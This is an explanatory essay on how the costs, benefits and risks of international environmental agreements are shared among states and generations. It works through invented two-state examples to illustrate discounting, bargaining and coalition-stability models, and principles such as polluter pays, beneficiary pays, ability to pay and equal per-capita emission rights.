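# How the risks, costs and benefits of international policy options are shared among states and across generations

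## What it means to share an international policy's costs and benefits

Governments negotiating over a problem that crosses borders, such as climate change, ozone loss or the next pandemic, choose among policy options, which are the courses of action they could agree on, including doing nothing for now. Each option has a total, which is its benefits minus its costs, and a distribution, which is how its costs, benefits and risks fall on particular countries and generations. Two options with the same total can leave people in very different positions.

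Economists usually call a policy beneficial if it raises overall welfare. *Distributional considerations*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), points out that such a policy can still leave some people no better off. Even a policy that reaches its goal at the lowest possible cost may fail politically if it harms one group badly.

A policy can raise overall welfare while leaving some generations worse off. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) simulates an economy in which twelve generations live side by side, and introduces a carbon tax that rises with the stock of past emissions. In the simulation, average warming came to about 2.7°C, against roughly 3°C without the tax, and overall welfare rose by the equivalent of 1.6% more consumption. The first generations, however, lost up to 5%. The overall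 figure therefore hides losses among the people who have to accept the tax first.

### A table of states and generations

The simplest way to see how a policy's costs, benefits and risks are shared is to write them out by group. Governments already do this for domestic policy. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's manual for comparing options, tells officials to set out each option's costs, benefits and risks in a summary table and to assess how they fall on different groups. For an international agreement, the groups are states and generations.

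An invented example has two states. State A has 100 million people earning $60,000 a year each, and State B has 300 million earning $6,000 each, so A earns $6 trillion a year and B earns $1.8 trillion. Both face a slow environmental threat. If they act now, they pay $78 billion once and the threat goes away. If they wait, they pay nothing today, but in 100 years the threat causes $100 billion of damage in A and $500 billion in B.

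| Acting now, compared with waiting | People living now | People living in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| **State A** | Cost: part of the $78 billion. Risk: the work costs more than planned. | Benefit: $100 billion of damage avoided. Risk: the work fails and some damage comes anyway. |
| **State B** | Cost: the rest of the $78 billion. Risk: the work costs more than planned. | Benefit: $500 billion of damage avoided. Risk: the work fails, with five times as much at stake as in A. |
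| **Both states** | Cost: $78 billion | Benefit: $600 billion |

A and B would negotiate how to divide the $78 billion. However they divide it, nobody in the table both pays and gains, because the costs are in one column and the benefits in the other. Five-sixths of the benefits go to the poorer state. The economist Thomas Schelling described climate policy in much these terms, in passages collected in *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling to the economics of climate change* (2026). He wrote that if the countries that can best afford it pay for cutting emissions, the money moves from well-off people in Western Europe, North America and Japan to the future residents of today's developing countries, who should by then be far richer than their ancestors.

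In *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?*, Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues modelled gains and burdens by region and generation together. They found that a carbon tax designed to give everyone the same gain would leave future generations in particular regions with exceptionally high compensatory payments. Totals by region alone or by generation alone would not show this.

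National practice makes it harder to assess how a policy's costs and benefits are shared, because governments tend to count only their own. HM Treasury defines the social value of a proposal as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. If State A's officials followed the same rule, they would count $100 billion of avoided damage and leave out the other $500 billion. The rule is a defensible basis for spending a state's own taxpayers' money, but a poor one for assessing a joint agreement.

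### Compared with what?

Every figure in the table is a difference from the baseline of waiting, which is what would happen without the agreement. Negotiators measure costs and benefits against this baseline. HM Treasury warns against assuming that nobody would act in that case. Under its rules, "business as usual" includes what people, firms and public bodies would do anyway to reach their goals, and it has its own costs and risks. Government action looks too attractive if officials exaggerate those costs and too unattractive if they understate them.

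Suppose State B would build sea walls over the coming century even without an agreement, halving its damage to $250 billion. The benefit of acting now then falls from $600 billion to $350 billion, and B's share of it falls from 83% to 71%. Including the walls in the baseline therefore changes both the total benefit and its distribution. Schelling worried about a related mistake, in which analysts apply a future climate to today's poor societies, leave out half a century of economic development, and so may exaggerate how vulnerable those societies will be.

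Baselines also affect bargaining, because a state that persuades others that its emissions would have doubled anyway can present a 50% rise as a sacrifice.

What negotiators choose to count can change who appears to owe whom. For almost every country, Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, estimated the future harm that one year of its emissions does to others and subtracted the harm that other countries' emissions do to it. By this measure, a country is a net debtor if its share of world emissions exceeds its share of world damage. Middle-income countries with carbon-heavy economies were debtors. Poor countries were creditors because they emit little and are vulnerable to climate change. Rich countries were also creditors because they emit relatively little for the size of their economies and suffer damage that is large in dollars.

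Agarwala and Tol attribute the surprising result partly to their choice to count current emissions and leave out historical ones, but that may not be the main cause. The pattern was roughly similar when they counted emissions from 1960 to 2015 instead, although a 1960 start still omits the early industrial period. Their assumption that a dollar of damage counts the same in a rich country as in a poor one probably matters more, as does the assumed vulnerability of the poor. When they made vulnerability fall four times as steeply with income, rich countries became debtors too.

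### Who pays inside a state

A row for State A treats 100 million people as a single payer, but A has to raise its money from somebody, and the choice of tax determines who pays. A tax is regressive if it takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones. *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (Linden, O'Donoghue and Sologon, 2026) reviewed 75 papers containing 217 estimates of who bears a carbon tax, across 71 countries. It found no standard method, and results for the same country sometimes conflict. For France, four studies it cites found a carbon tax regressive and one found the opposite.

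Studies repeatedly find that carbon taxes are more likely to be regressive in rich countries. In poor countries, the poorest households often buy little energy, so the tax falls more on households with higher incomes. One study cited by Linden and colleagues finds that the pattern changes at an average income of about $15,000 a year, though another review found no support for the pattern. If the pattern holds, the same tax could weigh most on the poor in State A and on the better-off in State B.

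How costs and benefits are split within a country can also affect how large the best total emission cuts are. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes work by Dennig and colleagues, who divided each of a model's 12 world regions into five income groups. When they assumed that future climate damage would fall disproportionately on the poorest groups, the model's best policy included considerably larger emission cuts than when damage was proportional to income. A model that represents each region by one average person cannot capture this effect.

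Most work on fairness among states leaves out how costs are divided within countries. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Equity & Global Climate Change*, for example, treats this division as important enough to need a separate analysis. The example of A and B also leaves it out, so a figure such as "1% of income" is an average, and some households will bear a higher cost.

### Money now and money later

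The table has $78 billion today in one column and $600 billion a century from now in the other. To compare them, economists convert the later sum into its present value, which is what a future cost or benefit counts as worth today. They choose a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which they mark down future amounts, and apply it once for every year of delay. At 2% a year:

$600 billion ÷ 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ $600 billion ÷ 7.24 ≈ $83 billion

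State A's part of the benefit is worth about $14 billion today and State B's about $69 billion. Together they are worth slightly more than $78 billion, so acting now looks barely worthwhile. Changing only the discount rate, to 3% a year, shrinks the whole benefit to $31 billion, and waiting looks better.

Governments disagree on the discount rate, which is partly a moral judgment. As of February 2026, the UK used 3.5% for the first 30 years and lower rates after that, according to HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026). The UK's formula combines a preference for having things sooner with the expectation that later people will be richer.

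### Fairness, equality and procedure

Negotiators argue about tables like this one in terms of equity. Equity is fairness in a division, which does not require equal amounts. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* defines equality as the principle that all human beings have equal worth, with equal opportunities, rights and obligations. It defines equity as the principle of being fair and impartial, and as a basis for understanding how societies distribute the costs and benefits of climate change and of the response to it. Someone can believe that everyone in A and B has equal worth and still think it unfair to charge them all the same amount.

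IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, lists equality, social welfare, merit and need as ways to justify a distribution. Its definition of distributive equity covers costs and risks as well as benefits.

The way states reach a decision can also be fair or unfair. The IPCC's *Who Should Pay for the Response?* distinguishes procedural equity, which concerns effective participation and equal treatment in making the decision, from consequential equity, which concerns who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. A policy can have one kind of equity without the other. A and B could negotiate fairly, with equal time, votes and access to experts, and still agree on a split that leaves B's people struggling to pay their share. A could also impose a split that is generous to B without consulting it.

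Equal votes and speaking time may not be enough to make a procedure fair. A state with few scientists and little money bargains badly even under the most neutral rules. This is why the philosopher Henry Shue, whose questions the IPCC adopts, asks what background distribution of wealth would make international bargaining fair. IPBES calls this contextual equity. People not yet born cannot take part at all, and anyone who speaks for them at the talks belongs to the generation that bears the policy's costs.

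### Three meanings of "equal"

If A and B decided to share the $78 billion equally, they would still have to settle what to make equal. The IPCC lists thirteen principles of equity for climate policy, and several of them equalize something: emission rights per person, the percentage by which each state cuts its emissions, the cost as a share of national income, or the change in welfare.

The most literal reading is that each person pays the same amount. With 400 million people, that is $195 each, or $19.5 billion for State A and $58.5 billion for State B. The poorer state, B, pays three times as much because it has three times as many people, and the payment is 3.3% of the average income there, compared with 0.3% in A.

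Under a second reading, each state pays the same share of its income. Together the states earn $7.8 trillion a year, so a 1% charge raises $78 billion. A pays $60 billion and B pays $18 billion, or $600 per person in A and $60 per person in B.

Costs can also be shared so that each country loses the same amount of wellbeing. This idea comes from tax theory, where the principle of equal sacrifice requires a tax to reduce everyone's utility, the economist's term for wellbeing, by the same amount. In *Equal Sacrifice and Fair Burden Sharing in a Public Goods Economy*, Buchholz and Peters (2007) apply this principle to countries that pay for a shared good such as climate protection. They argue that equal payments are equal sacrifices only when the contributors have the same income and preferences; otherwise the same payment is harder for some to bear.

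The split that produces equal loss depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as its recipient gets richer. If a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone with $6,000 as to someone with $60,000, A and B pay equal shares of their income. If it is worth a hundred times as much, A pays about $75.7 billion and B about $2.3 billion.

| What the states make equal | State A pays | State B pays | Cost per person in A and B |
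|---|---|---|---|
| Sum per head | $19.5 billion | $58.5 billion | $195 and $195 |
| Share of income | $60 billion | $18 billion | $600 and $60 |
| Loss of wellbeing, if a dollar matters 100 times as much in B | $75.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $757 and $8 |

Buchholz and Peters avoid guessing at that number by measuring a country's sacrifice as the amount of the shared good it would give up to get its contribution back. By this measure, a country sacrifices less for the same contribution if it is richer or cares more about the good. But the measure depends on each country's own preferences, which negotiators have reasons to misreport.

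The choice among these readings depends on which facts one considers relevant. Helm and Simonis (2000), in *Distributive Justice in International Environmental Policy*, illustrate this with two people who find a hundred-pound note on the pavement. Most of us would give each person half, but if we learned that one was rich and the other poor, we would give the poor one more. Helm and Simonis argue that the second judgment is about poverty, which has nothing to do with the note, and that analysing the two matters separately helps even those who care about both. A defender of the $195 charge could likewise say that B's poverty is a real problem but that a climate or ozone treaty is the wrong place to solve it.

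The argument seems weaker for sharing a cost than for sharing a windfall. The poor finder who gets only half of the note is still £50 better off. An average person in B who pays $195 loses 3.3% of a $6,000 income to prevent damage that will mostly occur after their death. Treating poverty as a separate issue does not reduce that loss.

All three readings are ways to divide the left-hand column of the table. They leave open whether the states should spend the $78 billion, which depends on how much the people in the right-hand column count. The main views of fair sharing can therefore be read as answers to two questions: how should states divide the cost among themselves, and how much weight should people living now give to people who will live later?

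## The view that each state should pay according to what it gains

No world government exists to make A or B pay. Each signs a treaty only if it chooses to and can usually leave later, so a division that leaves either of them worse off than having no treaty will probably not last. On this basis, Posner and Weisbach argue in *International Paretianism* (2013) that a climate treaty should advance the interests of every state that joins, and they accept that this rules out nearly all the major proposals. They urge people to stop trying to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth through a climate treaty, and to look for one that states expect to gain from joining. Their view takes its name from the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They apply the idea to whole states, so a treaty can pass their test and still harm many people inside a state that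 joins.

The view can be defended on moral grounds. If talks fail, B's people suffer $500 billion of damage a century from now, so an unfair treaty that A signs could leave them better off than a fair one that A rejects. Budolfson's *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change* sets out this realist argument, which concludes that compensating large emitters for cutting their emissions is intuitively unjust but should be promoted because it is the best outcome anyone can realistically hope for. Budolfson lists the philosopher John Broome, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Posner and Weisbach among the argument's supporters.

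### What A and B would agree to

At the 2% discount rate used earlier, the damage avoided is worth $13.8 billion today to A and $69.0 billion to B, and neither will pay more than that. Their payments must add up to $78 billion, so A's has to be between $9.0 billion and $13.8 billion. All three ways of sharing equally fall outside this range, because even the one that costs A least, the same sum from every person, would cost it $19.5 billion.

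Together the two states gain $82.8 billion − $78 billion = $4.8 billion from a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargains of this kind, which is to choose the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If A pays *a* and B pays *b*, both in billions of dollars, the product is:

(13.8 − a) × (69.0 − b), where a + b = 78

The product of the two states' gains is largest when each gains $2.4 billion, so A pays $11.4 billion and B pays $66.6 billion. If A gained $1.0 billion and B gained $3.8 billion, the product would be 3.8 instead of about 5.8.

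This calculation treats A as one person who lives for a century, although the people who pay are not the people who benefit. The realist argument, as Budolfson states it, concerns what *current* citizens of powerful nations will accept. By that stricter test, neither state would sign, whatever the split, unless its current citizens cared enough about later ones or received compensation.

### Why only a few countries join

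Two states are an easy case because neither gains enough to pay the whole $78 billion alone, so if either refuses, both go without. With many states, each can hope to enjoy the benefits while others do the work, which economists call free riding. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what states could achieve through self-enforcing agreements, since no third party can enforce them.

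Economists usually model this in two stages. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then choose the pollution cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. If π is a country's payoff, meaning its benefits minus its costs, and S is the group that has signed, the conditions are:

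- Internal stability: π(S) ≥ π(S without the country), for every member.
- External stability: π(S) ≥ π(S with the country added), for every outsider.

An example with ten identical countries shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose every country gains 1 from each unit of pollution that any country cuts, and cutting *q* units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts one unit. Members of an agreement take account of the benefit to all members, so each cuts three units in a three-country agreement and ten in a ten-country agreement.

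| Countries in the agreement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 403 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

If all ten countries sign, each has a net gain of 50. A country that leaves cuts one unit instead of ten and saves 49.5 in costs. The other nine then cut nine units each, so total cuts fall from 100 to 82 and the leaver loses 18 in benefits. It is still 31.5 better off, and the same would be true for any other member that left. A country that leaves a four-country agreement saves 7.5 and loses 6. With three members, the saving and the loss are both 4, so nobody has a reason to leave, and an outsider who joined would see its net gain drop from 15.5 to 14. The stable agreement therefore has three members,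 and the ten countries' combined net gain is 143, compared with 500 if all of them sign.

Barrett's models also gave discouraging results. When many countries share a resource, agreements do little better than no cooperation, even if countries deal with each other indefinitely and can punish those who cheat. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, also found that stable agreements tend to include only a fraction of the countries negotiating. According to Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, stable agreements in these early models typically have two or three members, unless countries have some extra incentive to join.

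Some models produce large stable agreements, but usually where cooperation would achieve little, which Barrett called the paradox of cooperation. The early climate treaties seem to fit this pattern. Almost every country signed the 1992 climate convention, which required no specific cuts, while only 38 accepted emission ceilings at Kyoto in 1997 (Finus 2008, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*).

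### Could every country stay in?

Other economists have used the same kind of model to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the "small stable coalitions" thesis with a "grand stable coalition" thesis, in which all countries cooperate. The grand coalition thesis relies on a concept from game theory called the core. A division of the gains from cooperation is in the core if no country or group of countries could do better by breaking away.

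Chander and Tulkens, in *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities*, applied this concept to cross-border pollution. Under their rule, each country receives its no-deal payoff plus a share of the total gain, usually in proportion to how much it suffers from additional emissions. B suffers five times as much damage as A, so B would get five-sixths of the $4.8 billion gain. A would pay $13.0 billion and B $65.0 billion.

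The two sides disagree mainly about what happens after a country leaves. Chander and Tulkens assume that the remaining members stop cooperating too. In the ten-country case, a country that left would get 9.5 instead of 50, so it would stay. Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco assume that the other nine keep cooperating, so the leaver would get 81.5.

Finus objects that the core involves a very strong punishment, and that a theory in which everyone cooperates cannot explain why real cooperation falls short. The punishment is also hard to believe, at least in this example, because the nine remaining countries would get 41.5 each if they kept cooperating and only 9.5 each if they gave up.

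But a country would also be naive to assume that the other nine will stay, since each has the same reason to leave. Grabisch and colleagues describe a middle position, from the economists Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, in which a country works out who else would leave before it decides. If countries reason this way, an eight-country agreement can hold in the example. If one member left, two more would follow, and the first would end up with 29.5 instead of 34. Eight countries achieve 403 of the possible 500, which means that much of the pessimism depends on how far ahead governments look.

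### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is another way to divide the gain. It gives each member the average of what it adds to the group across every order in which members could join. Suppose the same $78 billion project would also spare a third state, C, damage worth $20 billion today. A group gains nothing until its members' combined benefits exceed the cost. The table shows what each state adds, in billions of dollars, in each of the six possible orders.

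| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4.8 | 20.0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 24.8 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 4.8 | 0 | 20.0 |
| B, C, A | 13.8 | 0 | 11.0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 24.8 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 13.8 | 11.0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.4** | **10.9** | **8.5** |

Each state pays its benefit minus its gain, so A pays $8.4 billion, B pays $58.1 billion and C pays $11.5 billion. B gains the most because the project cannot happen without it.

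This division is in the core, but it may still fail. A and B would gain $4.8 billion by going ahead without C, and C would then get its full $20 billion without paying, compared with $8.5 billion if it joined. A could likewise leave the project to B and C and keep $13.8 billion.

Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, give a test for whether any division could hold such a group together. The sum of what each member would get if it alone left must not exceed the group's total gain. Here A would get $13.8 billion, B nothing and C $20 billion, which adds up to $33.8 billion, but the total gain is only $24.8 billion. No division can keep all three in unless A and C believe that leaving would wreck the project.

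### Adding a cost for leaving

Grabisch and colleagues combine the two approaches. In their model, countries join or leave one at a time, and a country with more to gain from moving is more likely to move next. The process stops when no country gains by moving. They then divide the members' gain based on the Shapley value, but they weight each order of moves by how likely it is and leave out orders in which some country ends up worse off than on its own.

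In one worked example, pollution harms three of four countries. Every sequence ends with an agreement between two of the three affected countries. This cuts emissions by 8% compared with no agreement, whereas an agreement among all four would cut them by 28%. The unaffected country is the main obstacle to full agreement, because its payoff would drop from 4.5 on its own to 3.076 if all four cooperated and nobody compensated it.

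Grabisch and colleagues then add a penalty for leaving, which could represent damage to a country's reputation. Once the penalty reaches 1.424, the amount the unaffected country would otherwise gain by leaving, an agreement of all four can form and last. Their way of sharing the gain restores the unaffected country to 4.5 and leaves the other three better off than under any two-country agreement.

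In this model, a cost of leaving makes full cooperation possible but unlikely. By the model's probabilities, the process still ends with two countries cooperating about 81% of the time, because an exit cost keeps members in without attracting outsiders. All four countries join only if the unaffected country starts the process. Grabisch and colleagues argue that countries looking ahead should choose the sequences that lead to full cooperation, since these give higher payoffs. But the exit cost needed for full cooperation is nearly a third of what the unaffected country earns alone. They mention that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. These exits suggest that the real cost of leaving is often too low to stop a government that wants to go.

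### Paying states to join

The more familiar remedy is a side payment, money or other help given to a state so that it benefits from joining. Carraro and Siniscalco found that members could enlarge an agreement by paying outsiders out of their own gains, but only with some form of commitment.

In the ten-country case, if three members persuade a fourth country to join, the newcomer's payoff falls from 15.5 to 14, while the original members' payoffs rise from 11.5 to 14. The original members can each pay the newcomer 0.5 and still gain, ending with 13.5. But any of them could then get 15.5 by leaving, so the larger agreement collapses unless they have committed to staying.

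Payments work much better when countries differ. Finus and McGinty found that well-designed payments allow all countries to cooperate under many patterns of unequal costs and benefits, sometimes with huge gains, and that very lopsided patterns help most. Suppose only one of the ten countries benefits from the cuts. It gets a payoff of 0.5 if it acts alone, but the total rises to 5 if it pays the other nine to cut one unit each. The nine don't benefit from the cuts, so they gain nothing by free riding, and covering their costs is enough to keep them in. The paying country would lose their cuts if it left. Most of the early papers therefore studied an unusually hard case by assuming that countries are identical.

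### The poorer and more exposed state pays most

In the two-state example, B pays 85% of the cost, which is $222 per person, or 3.7% of a year's income. A pays $114 per person, or 0.2%. Nash's formula does not adjust for this difference. Suppose a dollar matters a hundred times as much in B as in A. Multiplying B's gain by a hundred also multiplies the product of the two states' gains by a hundred, however they divide the cost, so the same division still gives the highest product.

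Greater exposure to the threat makes B's position worse. If waiting would cost B $1,000 billion in a century instead of $500 billion, acting now would be worth $138 billion to B today. B would then pay the whole $78 billion rather than wait, so A could contribute nothing and still benefit.

The no-deal point can also reward past harm. Suppose A's factories created the threat and the $78 billion is the cost of cleaning them up. B would then be paying A $66.6 billion to stop harming B. Posner and Weisbach want to keep past wrongs out of a climate treaty, but a bargain that starts from the present situation favors A, because A keeps the advantage that those wrongs gave it.

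Defenders of the view can point out that side payments need not flow from poor to rich. They go from states that gain to states that otherwise would not, so if the damage figures for A and B were swapped, A would pay $66.6 billion. This fairly answers the charge that the view always favours the rich, but it does not help B, since with the original figures A has no reason to pay more than $13.8 billion.

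Linking the agreement to another issue could change that limit. *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* (Sacco and Zaccour, 2019) describes two common versions, which are trade sanctions on countries that stay out and benefits reserved for members, such as trade or research agreements. If B could offer A a trade agreement worth $20 billion to A in return for helping to pay for the project, A would accept a bill of up to $33.8 billion. But A could also link issues, by threatening to close its own market unless B paid more. Because A's economy is more than three times as large as B's, linking issues may well favour A.

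Another reply is that bargaining theory is meant to predict what states will accept, not to show that the result is fair. That seems true of the theory, but Posner and Weisbach are recommending a kind of treaty, so they also need a reason to recommend only what states will accept. One such reason, from Budolfson's version of the realist argument, is that a just treaty helps no one if no state signs it.

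How much this reason rules out depends on what states want, which can change. Finus notes that economists can include ethical motives in a country's payoff. If A's voters care about people in B, A will pay more than $13.8 billion. If B's government would rather have no treaty than one it finds exploitative, the $66.6 billion deal is not feasible either. Bernstein (2016) adds that Posner and Weisbach's arguments do not rule out some principles of justice, including John Rawls's account of a just international order, under which states have obligations to secure basic human rights. Anyone who wants A to pay more can accept the bargaining analysis and still try to persuade A's citizens that they owe B something because of what A has done or can afford.

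## The view that responsibility, wealth and population should set each state's share

If A asked B to pay $66.6 billion, B's negotiators could reply that A's factories did most of the damage and that A's people earn ten times as much. Many philosophers think facts like these should decide who pays, whatever each state stands to gain. Some would charge the states that caused the harm, some the states that benefited from causing it, and others the states that can best afford to pay. Still others would give each person an equal right to use what is left of a shared resource such as the atmosphere.

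Treaties combine these ideas. The 1992 UN climate convention rests on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states must act, but to different degrees, and developed countries should take the lead. The International Court of Justice (2025) reads the principle as a need to distribute burdens equitably, taking account of past and current emissions and of states' different capabilities and circumstances, but it did not assign weights to these factors. Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, observes that many writers treat the competing principles as nearly interchangeable because all of them seem to place the burden on developed countries. Page argues that the principles differ much more than these writers suggest.

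Suppose the threat to states A and B comes from a gas that both have emitted for two centuries. A has released 32 billion tonnes and B 8 billion, so A caused 80% of the harm. Since 1990, A has released 14 billion tonnes and B 6 billion.

### Those who caused the harm should pay

Under the polluter-pays principle, which Page calls "contribution to problem", each state pays in proportion to its total past emissions, so A pays $62.4 billion and B pays $15.6 billion. Page divides the principle into three duties: to compensate victims, to cut and eventually stop the harmful activity, and to help people cope with harm that is now unavoidable.

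Total emissions over time matter more than this year's because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. According to IPCC figures that the Court cites, developed countries released 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries released 0.4%.

A could object that it didn't know its emissions were harmful. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and before then few governments understood the harm their emissions were doing. If a state is liable only for harm it could have foreseen, A's share falls to 70%, or $54.6 billion. Excluding emissions from before 1990 would also make a large difference in practice, since they account for 58% of all human greenhouse gas emissions up to 2019. Defenders of strict liability, such as the economist Eric Neumayer, think that causing the harm is enough to make a state liable. Ignorance seems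 a good reason not to punish A, but a weaker reason to make B pay part of A's share, since B's people knew no more and did less of the damage.

Most of the people responsible for early emissions are dead, so charging their descendants seems to take compensation from the wrong people. One answer is that states outlive their citizens, and taxpayers already repay bonds that earlier governments issued. This works less well where borders have moved. Page imagines a heavy emitter invading and absorbing a country with no emissions, so that the conquered people inherit a share of their conqueror's debt. Neumayer suggested counting emissions only from 1900, but many borders have changed since then, and the victims of earlier emissions would get nothing.

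A stranger difficulty is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Industrialisation changed who met whom, and therefore which children were born. Very few people alive today can say that past emissions left them worse off, because without those emissions they would not exist. Hardly anyone concludes that emitters owe nothing, but the problem makes it hard to base responsibility for past emissions on the ordinary idea of harming someone.

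The principle also does not account for poverty. India and Canada each released a little over 2% of the world's carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2002, so under the principle they would owe roughly equal amounts, even though India is far poorer and has over thirty times as many people.

### Those who benefited should pay

State A's people still live off the wealth that two centuries of cheap energy built. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, the states that gained most from past emissions owe the most. This avoids the objections that past emitters did not know the harm they were causing and that many of them are now dead, because the principle charges living people for gains they still hold, whether or not they did anything wrong.

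The people who inherited these gains never asked for them, though, and could not have refused them. Their ancestors also attached no conditions. Page replies that, under fair reciprocity, people who cannot repay their benefactors can settle the debt by protecting others, including future generations. Page also thinks the non-identity problem is less serious here, because coming into existence with a good life can be good for a person, even though it makes no sense to say the person would otherwise have been worse off.

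Measuring the benefit is probably the bigger obstacle. In *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions to the Paris Agreement*, Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025) used each country's fossil fuel sales since 1900 as a stand-in for benefit, and credited sales from colonies to the colonial power. They acknowledge that a fuel company's profits may not stay in the country where it drills, or reach most of the people there. Benefits also cross borders. If B's people received a fifth of the gains from A's industry, for example through cheaper medicines and machines, B would owe a fifth of the cost, or $15.6 billion, the same amount it owes for its emissions.

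### Those who can afford it should pay

Henry Shue's version of the ability-to-pay principle is that, when everyone has to contribute to something, those with the most resources should contribute the most, however the problem arose. Page shows the appeal of this by imagining that climate change were entirely natural. Nobody would have caused it, so a principle based on responsibility would not require anyone to help its victims, even if rich countries could easily do so.

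Page amends Shue's principle to protect states that are richer than others but can only just meet their own people's basic needs. Only income above some threshold counts. If the threshold is $10,000 a head, A has $5 trillion above it and B has none, so A pays the full $78 billion.

National averages hide differences in income within each country. If a tenth of B's people earn $30,000 each and the rest earn about $3,300, B has $600 billion of income above the threshold, and its share of the cost becomes $8.4 billion. A has poor people too. In 2006, 36.5 million people in the United States were below the national poverty line, and a rule based only on national averages treats them as part of a rich country that can afford to contribute.

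Page examines two schemes from 2007 that show how much this matters. Oxfam gave each country a score based partly on the UN's Human Development Index, a national average of income, health and education. It exempted every country below 0.9 on the index, so Russia, China and Brazil, including their billionaires, owed nothing. Portugal owed a share on its 2004 score of 0.904 but would have owed nothing on its 2005 score of 0.897.

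The other scheme, Greenhouse Development Rights, measures a country's capacity by adding up individual incomes above $9,000 a year. It weights capacity at 60% and emissions since 1990 at 40%. On the data then available, the United States would pay 34.3% of the world's climate costs, the European Union 26.6%, China 7.0% and India 0.3%. The scheme accounts for rich people in poor countries much better than Oxfam's index did, but it still lets each government choose whom to collect the money from.

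Critics of the ability-to-pay principle usually object that it treats rich states the same whether or not they caused the problem. If a third state were as wealthy as A but had always run on hydropower, it would owe as much per person as A does. Most people would find that unfair, which suggests that the principle appeals to them partly because they tacitly assume the rich caused the problem.

### Combining the principles

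The philosopher Simon Caney, whose account Page sets out and criticises, combines responsibility with ability to pay. Caney would have everyone stay within a safe quota of emissions and compensate others for exceeding it. The world's rich would pay for harm that no living person is responsible for, such as harm from natural changes in climate or from the emissions of people who have died. They would also have a duty to discourage others from breaking the rules.

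In a rough version for A and B, nobody is at fault for emissions before 1990. Those emissions caused half the harm, so A pays $39 billion of the cost because it can afford to. The states divide the other $39 billion according to their emissions since 1990, so A pays another $27.3 billion and B pays $11.7 billion.

| Rule for sharing the $78 billion | State A pays | State B pays |
|---|---|---|
| All past emissions | $62.4 billion | $15.6 billion |
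| Emissions since 1990 | $54.6 billion | $23.4 billion |
| Income above $10,000 a head | $78 billion | Nothing |
| Caney's approach, applied to states | $66.3 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 60% income above $10,000 a head, 40% emissions since 1990 | $68.6 billion | $9.4 billion |

Page criticises Caney for not weighting the different duties, which leaves it unclear what a poor country with high emissions would owe. Page also thinks it is a mistake to count emissions only from a date as recent as 1990, because this is lenient to Russia and other former Soviet economies, whose emissions had already peaked, and harsh on countries that industrialised late. Page would use ability to pay to decide which states contribute, past benefits to set their provisional shares, and then past emissions to adjust those shares.

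Caney's structure still has an advantage over the 60/40 split because Caney gives a reason for moving from one principle to the other. The split needs a separate argument for its percentages, and its designers gave little justification for them. The table shows that this choice matters less for A than the choice between this family of views and the bargaining view, since every rule here charges A at least $54.6 billion, about four times the $13.8 billion that the project is worth to it.

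### An equal right to emit

States can divide rights to pollute as well as costs. Suppose A now emits 400 million tonnes a year and B 200 million, and they agree to a combined limit of 400 million. If every person is entitled to an equal share, A gets 100 million tonnes and B gets 300 million, or one tonne per person. The reasoning is that nobody made the atmosphere, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else.

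A need not cut its own emissions by three quarters. Suppose the cheapest way to reach 400 million tonnes is for A to emit 260 million and B 140 million, and permits trade at $50 a tonne. A then buys permits for 160 million tonnes from B for $8 billion a year. Kverndokk and Rose (2008), in *Equity and Justice in Global Warming Policy*, use the Coase theorem to explain why such trading is useful. If trading costs little and the payments don't much change what people buy, the cuts happen wherever they cost least, however the states divide the permits. Negotiators can therefore argue about fairness without raising the total cost.

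The main alternative is grandfathering, in which each state's share is proportional to its current emissions. A emits two thirds of the total today, so it would get about 267 million tonnes, or 2.7 tonnes a person. B would get 133 million, or 0.4 tonnes a person. With the same cuts and the same permit price, B would instead pay A about $330 million a year.

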